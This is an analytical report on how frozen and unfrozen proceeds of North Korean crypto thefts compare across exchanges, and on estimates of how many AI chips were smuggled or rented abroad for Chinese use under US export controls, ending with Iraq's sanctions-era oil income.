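Governments disrupt some campaigns. In November 2026 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized cloud servers behind FaceStealer, a campaign that used deepfake videos and fraudulent online meetings. By then the campaign had taken more than $400 million over 18 months, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). Nobody has counted the thefts that exchanges prevented, so the totals stolen can't show how much more North Korea would have taken if its hackers had been unknown.

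### Holding: three thefts compared

The thieves took most of the Binance money in about 20 minutes from 20:05 UTC on 29 October. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing TRM Labs' analysis, reports that Tether blocked $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep and Circle blocked $823 million in USDC three minutes later. Tether's total then rose to nearly $1.57 billion, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). With Circle's $823 million, that makes about $2.4 billion. TRM Labs' count of nearly $2.7 billion by 30 October also includes freezes by the Arbitrum Security Council, which has emergency powers over a network that runs on top of Ethereum.

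Issuers did most of the freezing on the first day, and over the next three weeks and more, several agencies and many companies added at most $0.2 billion. On 12 November the US Justice Department still put the total at more than $2.7 billion, and on 20 November Elliptic estimated it at $2.85 billion. Three days later, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gave a figure of over $2.9 billion, which combines money that the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return. Binance's early figure of about $3 billion seems to have been a little high. CNA's *Binance freezes assets after US$6.3 billion heist, crypto industry's biggest* describes it as the amount "located so far".

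The table compares Binance with Bybit and with KelpDAO, a lending-related service built on Ethereum, using the early freezes for each.

| Theft | Amount lost | Frozen early on | Share frozen | Not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1,460 million | about $45 million | 3% | about $1,415 million |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | about $75 million | 26% | about $217 million |
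| Binance, October 2026 | $6,360 million | nearly $2,700 million | 42% | about $3,660 million |

Defenders froze 3% of the money stolen from Bybit and 42% of the money stolen from Binance in 2026. But the Binance theft was more than four times as large, so the amount they failed to freeze rose from about $1.4 billion to $3.7 billion. The share frozen is the more useful figure for an exchange that wants its money back. The unfrozen amount is more useful for judging what North Korea could buy, because the cost of a missile programme doesn't depend on how much the thieves lost. The unfrozen Binance money exceeds the country's entire recorded trade gap of $2.19 billion in 2025.

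### Where the unfrozen money went

TRM Labs found $2.4 billion of the unfrozen Binance money in 18,270 bitcoin and more than 420,000 ether on 30 October. The published figures account for only part of the remaining amount, about $1.3 billion.

Some of the remainder was in other tokens that the thieves had not yet sold. UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) reports that about $296 million had left Binance through the XRP Ledger, the blockchain of the token XRP. According to CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026), the FBI saw the thieves converting stolen assets mostly into ether, and their holding grew to 602,402 ether by 17 November. The extra 182,000 ether were worth about $330 million at that day's price.

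A similar gap appears in Elliptic's later figures. Of the $6.43 billion it counts as stolen, $2.85 billion was frozen or seized by 20 November and about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft, leaving $1.2 billion unaccounted for. Bitcoin and ether had each lost about a fifth of their value since the theft, which explains part of the gap. On holdings of $2.4 billion, that is a loss of nearly $0.5 billion. The thieves had also moved some money through mixing services, and they may have got poor prices by selling obscure tokens in a hurry.

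### Does the kind of asset explain the difference?

The simplest explanation for the rising frozen share is that the thieves took different types of assets. The assets stolen from Bybit were almost entirely ether and tokens that stand in for ether, so Tether and Circle could block very little. But Binance lost large amounts of stablecoins.

A rough calculation supports this. At the time of the theft, the Binance haul included about $1.47 billion in bitcoin and about 200,000 ether on Ethereum, worth about $0.45 billion. If the $0.3 billion taken on the XRP Ledger was mostly XRP, which nobody can freeze either, then no issuer could have frozen at least $2.2 billion of the haul. At most $4.1 billion was in tokens that somebody might have blocked, and defenders froze roughly 65% of that. At the same rate, they would have frozen none of a haul with no stablecoins, which is close to the 3% frozen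 at Bybit. So the share frozen could have risen from 3% to 42% without defenders getting any better at freezing.

They may still have become better. Speed matters because a thief can exchange a token that has an issuer for one that doesn't. TRM Labs' count of more than 420,000 ether on 30 October is over twice what the thieves had taken on Ethereum, and the smaller networks held too little of the haul to explain the difference, so the thieves must have swapped a lot of other cryptocurrency into ether within hours. Some of the roughly $1.4 billion in tokens that had an issuer but escaped probably left this way. If Tether and Circle had acted after five minutes instead of 40, the frozen share would presumably have been higher.

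The KelpDAO theft shows that a thief's ability to keep stolen cryptocurrency also depends on the network holding it. Arbitrum's council can intervene on its own network, so stolen ether is less safe for a thief there than on Ethereum itself. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that the laundering sped up shortly after Arbitrum became involved, and that the security firm Cyvers saw about $175 million move into two new wallets. Freezing some of the money may have hurried the thieves into moving the rest.

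There are too few cases to separate the effect of the kind of asset stolen from the effect of the speed of the response. But the kind of asset limits how much even the fastest response can stop. If thieves take only bitcoin, an instant response by every issuer stops nothing until the bitcoin reaches a business that can refuse it.

The power to freeze stablecoins also pushes thieves into assets whose prices fluctuate. The 18,270 stolen bitcoin were worth $1.47 billion when they left Binance. At the price implied by Elliptic's figures in late November, they were worth about $1.12 billion, a loss of nearly $350 million. Stablecoins would have kept their value but could have been frozen. Prices could just as easily have risen, so the defenders did not cause the loss, but the thieves could not avoid the price risk while they waited.

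### Freezing is different from recovering

A freeze keeps tokens from the thief without giving them to anyone else. On 23 November the Justice Department asked a federal court to order the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC, held at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. Circle had already blocked these addresses, but it told investigators that it couldn't move the tokens. It agreed to issue the same amount in new USDC to the United States if the court orders the forfeiture, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Justice Department Seeks Forfeiture of Over $1.1 Billion in Binance Hack*.

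Headlines about recovery can count the same money more than once. The $1.1 billion that the US is trying to recover from the Binance hack is part of the total that defenders had already frozen, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*. Circle blocked the money first, a court restrained it on 12 November, and the US then filed a forfeiture claim for it. Binance had not yet received any of it through that claim, and had meanwhile covered its customers' losses with its own money.

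Delays in recovering stolen funds hardly affect what an exposed actor can acquire. As long as the block holds, a dollar that Circle has blocked is as useless to North Korea as one that a court has returned to its owner. A stablecoin company can keep a block in place indefinitely without cooperation from the thief's host country, whereas stopping a coal ship at a Chinese port depends on Chinese customs officers.

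Court orders have less effect on assets without an issuer. According to UA.News' *Analytics firm Elliptic detects movement of $247 mln*, a court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order that forbids the attackers to move assets held on exchanges but can't stop transfers from wallets they control. The court was due to consider on 1 December whether 18 companies should hand over assets they had already frozen.

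### Converting: fast swaps and slow cash

Public discussion often treats the two steps of converting stolen cryptocurrency as one. The thieves first swap one cryptocurrency for another, usually ending with bitcoin, and hide where it came from. They then have to exchange it for money or goods. The swaps happen on public ledgers, but the second step mostly doesn't.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the thieves had turned about 86% of the money stolen from the exchange into bitcoin within a month. At that stage investigators could still trace almost 89% of the money and had frozen 3.5%. By late April, two months after the theft, the traceable share had fallen to about 69%, about 28% had "gone dark", in Zhou's phrase, and the frozen share had risen only to 3.8%.

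Chainalysis describes a typical laundering cycle of about 45 days after a large North Korean theft. In the first days, the thieves use swaps and mixing services to hide the link between the money and the theft. They then spread it across more blockchains and exchanges, and from about the third week move it towards services that can turn it into cash, many of them run by Chinese-speaking brokers. The pattern is an average of earlier cases, and two thefts in autumn 2026 fit it poorly.

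The exchange Bitget lost about $387.5 million on 24 September 2026. The thieves left the stolen bitcoin alone for six weeks, then put nearly all of it, worth about $161 million, through mixers between 6 and 17 November. That is an average of about $14.6 million a day, based on CoinGape's figures. When the mixing finished, about 54 days after the theft, the money still hadn't reached a broker, as far as anyone could tell.

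After the first rush of swaps, the Binance thieves also waited, for more than two weeks. From 17 November they moved about 488,000 ether, four fifths of what they had held, out of their main reserves. Some ten days later, four weeks after the theft, they had exchanged only about 125,000 ether for bitcoin, or 21% of their ether. The Bybit thieves had exchanged nearly everything four weeks after their theft. Elliptic followed the operation through more than 27,000 wallets, 16 blockchains and about 90,000 transactions.

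The thieves may have slowed down because the FBI's public list and the attention of the whole industry made swapping harder. $3.5 billion may also have been too much to push through these services at once, or the thieves may have seen no need to hurry. The two delays suggest patience at least as much as obstruction, because no blocked attempt is visible during either of them.

Mixing is probably the tighter constraint. A coinjoin combines bitcoin from several owners in one transaction, so observers can no longer tell whose coins are whose. Elliptic had traced at least $247 million of the Binance money into coinjoins by 20 November, and about $389 million a week later. At that rate of roughly $20 million a day, the $2.35 billion still in linked wallets on 20 November would take about four months to mix. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects the laundering to last months or even years.

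Swaps cost little. THORChain's fees of up to $1 million on more than $600 million come to less than 0.2%. The larger cost comes at the end, when a broker buys the tokens for cash or bank money. Elliptic says the launderers will still need such a broker after the mixing. The broker pays less than the market price for stolen bitcoin because an exchange might later freeze it. For the thief, this discount has the same effect as a price premium on goods. At a 20% discount he needs a quarter more bitcoin for each dollar of goods, and at 50% he needs twice as much.

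Reliable figures for the discounts North Korea accepts are scarce because the deals take place off the ledger. We can still work out how large a discount would make the theft pointless. Suppose the launderers eventually sell $3.5 billion of the Binance money.

| Invented discount | What North Korea receives |
|---|---|
| 20% | $2.8 billion |
| 50% | $1.75 billion |
| 90% | $0.35 billion |

Even at a 90% discount, this one theft would bring in about as much as a year's sales of coal and iron ore to China. A Russian factory may decide to go without a machine that sells for four times the normal price, but a thief has paid little for the tokens and can accept almost any price. Redbord told Reuters that "They don't have to get a lot off" for the theft to be worthwhile. The total haul was about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output.

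Thieves who wait to move stolen tokens can still have them blocked long after the theft. Hackers stole about $100 million from the blockchain company Harmony in June 2022 and left much of it dormant after an early round of mixing. When they moved it months later, Elliptic traced some of it to accounts at two exchanges, which froze $1.4 million, according to The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*. The freeze came at the point where the thieves needed a company's help, but it caught only about 1.4% of the money.

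### What reaches Pyongyang

Theft gives a better denominator for a leakage rate than trade does, because investigators know how much the thieves took. Of the $6.43 billion of Binance money, $2.85 billion is frozen, so at most about 56% can leak. For Bybit the ceiling was about 96%. Both figures describe what the thieves may still be able to use, not what North Korea has spent.

The lower limit for Binance was close to zero at the end of November. Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, said there was little evidence that the stolen cryptocurrency had been converted to cash and that the hackers probably still controlled most of it. He also noticed that the mixing increasingly happened at particular hours of the day, which could mean that launderers in China had taken over some of the money, though the timing doesn't prove it. If a launderer in China has bought the tokens, North Korea may already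 have been paid without the payment appearing on a ledger.

Once a broker has paid for the stolen bitcoin, investigators can trace the bitcoin but not the payment. North Korea might bring that money home, leave it in a foreign account or pay a supplier with it directly, so even complete bank records from Pyongyang could miss some of the spending. The tracing firms' totals are therefore good evidence of how much North Korea can steal and hold, but poor evidence of how much fuel, equipment or labour it has bought with the proceeds. The missile and nuclear programmes have continued through all these thefts, but they also continued when the thefts were far smaller, so their continuation does not show how much they depend on stolen money.

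## Smuggled AI chips: estimating a flow that nobody records

Investigators can trace stolen bitcoin on a public ledger, but no such ledger exists for AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. Smugglers have brought them in anyway, probably several hundred thousand by the end of 2025. These chips provide a large part of the computing power inside China, but they are probably a small part of what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

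### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's first broad rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia, the American designer of most leading AI chips, then made two models for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but roughly the same arithmetic performance as the chips it could no longer sell there. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them within a year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, ended those sales in October 2023 with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

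Nvidia's next model for China was the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic performance of the H200 but fast memory that suits it to running trained models. China bought about 1.5 million before April 2025, when Washington began to require an export licence. Washington reversed that decision in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20, so this lawful route stayed largely closed.

President Trump opened another route in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a company's shipments of a chip to China to half the volume it ships to American customers.

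Few of the AI chips approved for sale to China seem to have arrived. Suppliers asked to sell 3.4 million and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the U.S. records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". A Commerce official told the committee in July 2026 that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

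The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers third countries. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs an American licence, unless the buyer is a company headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. The Commerce Department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only the part of the rule on renting chips remotely. The requirement for the five countries appears in law firms' guides, including Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals between preapproved companies.

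For more than two years before this, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but in May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* describes how data centres spread through Southeast Asia in the meantime.

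### Counting the chips that left lawful supply chains

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It combines two separate calculations, one based on chips that go missing on the way to customers outside China and one based on chips on sale inside China.

To estimate diversion, it listed allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and press investigations. Smugglers deal in several models of chip, so it converted the chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, measured in basic arithmetic operations per second. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that.

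The larger, at about 141,000, is the case of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, alleging that Supermicro employees directed servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, from which brokers sent most of them on to China. The prosecutors argue that the front company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. But they give an explicit amount only for April and May 2025, when servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China.

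If only the $510 million had reached China, the Supermicro entry would fall from 141,000 H100-equivalents to about 29,000, and the total for the whole list from 282,000 to about 170,000.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for another 111,000. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. The imports included at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's entry for Megaspeed consists of the missing 50,000 chips. An inventory gap is weaker evidence than a shipping record, since the chips could have been in storage or in a third country.

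In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Authorities had by then been investigating the company for over two years, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed could therefore keep buying from Nvidia for at least half a year after the investigation began.

The remaining cases are much smaller. The firmest evidence comes from an American case in which 1,776 H100s are thought to have reached China, and which ended in a plea deal. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud over transactions worth $390 million, involving servers that media reports linked to Nvidia chips.

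### From 282,000 alleged chips to an estimate of 530,000

Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion is about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Dividing the alleged total of 282,000 by Epoch AI's median detection rate of about 25% would give about 1.1 million, roughly twice that median.

The difference arises because it discounts the allegations before scaling them up. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It sets a similar range for each case, then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, with a median accuracy of 80%. The midpoints of these ranges give a rough idea of the effect.

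| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Alleged total | 282,000 |
| After counting 75% of Supermicro and 50% of Megaspeed | about 191,000 |
| After a reporting accuracy of 80% | about 153,000 |
| After dividing by a detection rate of 24.5% | about 624,000 |

This illustration does not reproduce the model, which also discounts the smaller cases and draws every quantity at random thousands of times. Working backwards from the published median gives 530,000 × 0.245, or about 130,000 chips after all the discounts, which is 46% of the alleged total.

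The report's main text gives a detection rate of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. The difference hardly changes the median or upper end of the estimated flow, but it does change the lower end. With 130,000 chips left after the discounts, a detection rate of 80% implies a true flow of 163,000 chips, while 60% implies 217,000.

The detection rate for 2025 may also still be rising, because other investigations could be under way that are not yet public. In the Supermicro case, BIS stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Repeating the calculation in two years will probably involve a longer list of cases, which would need a higher detection rate.

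### Counting the chips on sale in China

Selling controlled chips is legal within China, though bringing them there breaks American law. Sellers therefore look for customers fairly openly, and reporters can count them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

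Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added chips that buyers import without using a seller, assuming that about 82% of the flow goes through sellers. Using a middle value from each range, 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each would sell about 117,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000. The method's actual result should be higher, because a few very large dealers probably raise the average above 1,560 chips per seller.

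The 2025 estimate uses a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers, since fewer reporters had counted them. It also allows for much larger dealers from April to July, when the H20 was banned. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times report, estimated from contracts and interviews that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in those three months. One dealer reportedly handled almost $400 million of these sales. The timing suggests that some buyers turn to smugglers when a lawful route closes.

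The median estimate for the resale side is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because the estimate multiplies two uncertain numbers. If there are twice as many sellers as expected and each sells three times as much, the total is six times as large.

### Why the combined figure is 660,000

The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gave the diversion side more weight because the evidence for individual cases is firmer there, but the result is closer to the resale side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000.

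This happens because the model repeatedly draws one value from each estimate and averages them, and occasional very high values pull these averages up. Suppose that two estimates are each equally likely to be 300, 500 or 1,300, so both have a median of 500. The nine equally likely pairs have averages from 300 to 1,300, with a median of 800. The extremes also become rarer, since an average of 300 requires both draws to be 300, so the combined interval is narrower than either original interval.

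Averaging the two estimates justifies a narrower interval only if their errors are unrelated, and here the errors are partly shared. Five of the reported cases appear in both lists. The Financial Times also named Supermicro's servers as popular on the black market, so some of the chips in its $1 billion may be the same ones as in the indictment. If reporters have exaggerated the trade, both estimates are too high. The true interval is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

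### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two other estimates give totals of the same order. The first is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper simulates smuggling through small purchases by shell companies and large purchases by cloud providers that act as fronts.

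ChinaTalk added a similar simulation of 2025 to that result for 2024 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
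| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Part of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. ChinaTalk counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100, while CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are older and much weaker. For 2025, ChinaTalk also assumed fewer of the newest chips than Epoch did, including the B200, which counts as about two and a half H100s.

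The agreement between the totals is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's figure includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch took its ranges for the number of sellers and their sales from CNAS. All three rely on much the same newspaper reports and prosecutions, so an error in that shared material would move them all in the same direction. The estimates also change a good deal when a new case appears. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges.

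ChinaTalk has one independent check, but it covers Chinese companies' total computing power, not smuggled chips alone. A colleague who had not seen the supply-side figures estimated how much computing power these companies would need to train and run their models. The demand and supply calculations both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a total that includes lawful purchases, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. Smuggled chips are only 16% of it, so the two totals would still roughly agree if the smuggling estimate were off by half.

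CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

### The gap in the trade figures through Malaysia

Customs records offer evidence that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It describes the difference as consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion.

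At the prices in Epoch's list of cases, $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the servers held H100s or the mix of chips in the Supermicro case. That is a fifth to a quarter of the 660,000, which is plausible for one route among several. If resale mark-ups raised the declared value, there would be fewer chips.

Mirror statistics can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country records their expected destination. A server shipped from a Malaysian factory to Hong Kong and later to the mainland could therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China, even if it held no controlled chips. The gap is good evidence of smuggling worth billions of dollars, but it can't show whether the total is 300,000 chips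 or 1.5 million.

C4ADS looked for diverted chips in a narrower set of documents, six months of government records, and counted only chips that the records name explicitly. It found a consistent pattern of movement but says that its count almost certainly understates the volume.

### One leak under several denominators

The 660,000 chips can be a third or a thirtieth of the total, depending on the total used. Their share of the quantity that defines a leakage rate is unknown.

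The third figure is the smuggled share of the computing power located in China at the end of 2025. The alleged cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought lawfully or made itself, so that supply was about 1.2 million. Adding 660,000 smuggled chips gives a total of about 1.9 million, of which 35% were smuggled. The interval is again wide, from 19% if 290,000 chips were smuggled to 57% if 1.6 million were.

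The smuggled AI chips are equal to about 3% of the world's stock, which is about 20 million H100-equivalents. They roughly matched what the American AI company xAI had at the time. CNAS (2023), a forecast made before most of the smuggling, put the best case for smugglers at about 4% of the AI chips produced worldwide in 2025. The outcome was not far below that, although the forecast counted one year's chips and the 3% measures computing power accumulated over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* adds that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American cloud companies.

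The leakage rate depends on how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Suppose it would have held 15%, 25% or 40% of the world's 20 million.

| Invented share without controls | What China would have held | Smuggled chips as a share of that | All chips in China as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 million | 22% | 62% |
| 25% | 5 million | 13% | 37% |
| 40% | 8 million | 8% | 23% |

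The third column is the leakage rate for smuggled chips. The last column also counts lawful purchases and China's own chips, so it shows the share of demand that all the chips in China would have met. This share treats Chinese and American chips with the same arithmetic performance as equally good, though few buyers seem to believe they are. According to CNAS, only two of the 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

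Licence applications offer a rare clue to real demand. Between December 2025 and May 2026, suppliers asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, most or all of them roughly as powerful as an H100 or better. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling in all of 2025 is 480,000, or 14% of that. The comparison is loose, because some applications may have been duplicates or orders for later delivery, and customers who expect their orders to be cut often ask for more than they need. But even if real demand was only half of what suppliers applied for, smuggling in 2025 would have met about 28% of it. A change of policy in Washington could also supply more computing power than years of smuggling, since the 879,000 chips that BIS approved would have exceeded Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

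This is much less than Russia seems to have obtained of the goods on the high-priority list. Russia could replace many coalition products with Chinese ones, but nobody outside the controls makes a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips in large numbers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### What buyers pay and what they do without

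Smuggled chips usually sell for 50% to 100% more than the manufacturer's price. In one case in Epoch AI's list, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28%. Russia paid China a much higher premium for high priority goods in 2025, 300% on average, though its premium on chips was the smallest of any category.

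Even at such prices, a smuggled chip could be a better buy than a lawful one. China paid almost $18 billion for H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The restricted chips that dealers sold during the H20 ban cost about $1 billion for 44,000 H100-equivalents, or $23,000 each. This comparison understates the H20's value for running models, where its fast memory mattered more than arithmetic. But for a company that wanted to train a large model, the control had made lawful chips more expensive than smuggled ones.

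Nvidia does not service clusters built from smuggled chips and has called such data centres "a losing proposition". It has a commercial interest in saying so, since smuggling weakens its case that it can be trusted to sell abroad. Independent engineers may be able to do many of the repairs, though ChinaTalk regards the question as open. If they can't, smuggled chips will drop out of use faster than lawful ones, and a count of arrivals will overstate the computing power China still has.

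AI chips do not seem to have been severely scarce in China in 2024. A Financial Times report from that September, cited by CNAS, found that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. A shortage would normally push rents up, though rents also depend on other things, such as demand, electricity and competition between cloud companies.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use chips without bringing them into China by renting them in a data centre abroad. American rules restricted the sale of chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. But BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule on remote access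 as a significant shift from that advice.

Renting was probably a larger source of computing power than smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates what China can use from each source.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought lawfully from foreign companies | over 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
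| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The rental figure is the most uncertain of the four, according to the study. It comes from a simulation based on known clusters, mostly in Southeast Asia, with an allowance for unreported ones. None of the four large American cloud companies would disclose how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use these chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. The delay also matters less if the data travels once and the training happens in one place. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models in data centres there, and planned to take the models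 home. For such training, a rented chip abroad can replace a smuggled one almost completely.

American officials and companies cannot easily reach a smuggled chip once it is running in China. A rented chip is easier to cut off because it stays with a provider that can end the service and wants to keep buying from Nvidia. In this respect, a rented chip resembles a stablecoin, which its issuer can block, while a smuggled chip is more like bitcoin in the thief's own wallet.

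The November 2026 rule uses this power. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). To keep all the computing power in ChinaTalk's median estimate under the limit, Chinese companies would have to spread it over nearly 1,400 separate data centres. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see.

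A company could challenge the rule by arguing that existing law does not give BIS authority over remote access. BIS had supported a bill in Congress to grant it that authority, which suggests that it had doubts too. Enforcement also relies on host governments. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add further countries to the five that now need licences.

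Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips. Some of their customers may move to smaller providers, buy Chinese chips or turn to smugglers, as some did when the H20 ban closed a lawful route in 2025.

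## Cases in which access stayed closed

Russia, North Korea and the smugglers who supply China with AI chips all kept getting at least some of what others tried to deny them. These cases are known for their leaks, so they can't show what exposed actors usually manage to acquire.

Suppose, as an invented example, that others expose 100 actors and put them all under controls.

| What happened after exposure | Actors | Chance that researchers study one | Actors studied |
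|---|---|---|---|
| Kept acquiring for years | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Stopped within a year | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 22 |

In the published studies, 18 of 22 actors (82%) kept acquiring assets, but only 20 of all 100 exposed actors (20%) did. The 20% may be too low, because an actor that evades a control unnoticed looks the same as one that gave up. If 15 of the 80 apparent failures were undetected successes, the true share would be 35%, still far below 82%.

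Nobody has a full list of exposed actors, so the share that keep acquiring assets is unknown. Studying selected failures doesn't reveal that share, but it helps show what lasting evaders have that others lack. Iraq under UN sanctions, A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network and the ransomware group LockBit are very different actors, but each lost access to something it had relied on.

### Iraq: oil money without the weapons

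The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. From 1996 an oil-for-food programme let the country sell oil to buy food and medicine. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had made about $11 billion from illicit oil sales (Los Angeles Times, *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports*). More than $8 billion came from oil deals with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt, and an estimated $1.7 billion from abuse of the $60 billion oil-for-food programme (Lawrence Journal-World, *Iraq made billions on illicit deals*). A separate inquiry put the illicit income for 1997–2003 at $10.2 billion (MEMRI, 2005).

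The Iraq Survey Group found that illicit oil income, trade with neighbours and the oil-for-food programme let Iraq's economy recover between 1996 and 2000 from the depression that followed the invasion of Kuwait. Even so, Iraq never rebuilt its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. Missiles were a partial exception. In early 2003 UN inspectors found that one type flew further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq had imported engines for it in breach of the embargo.

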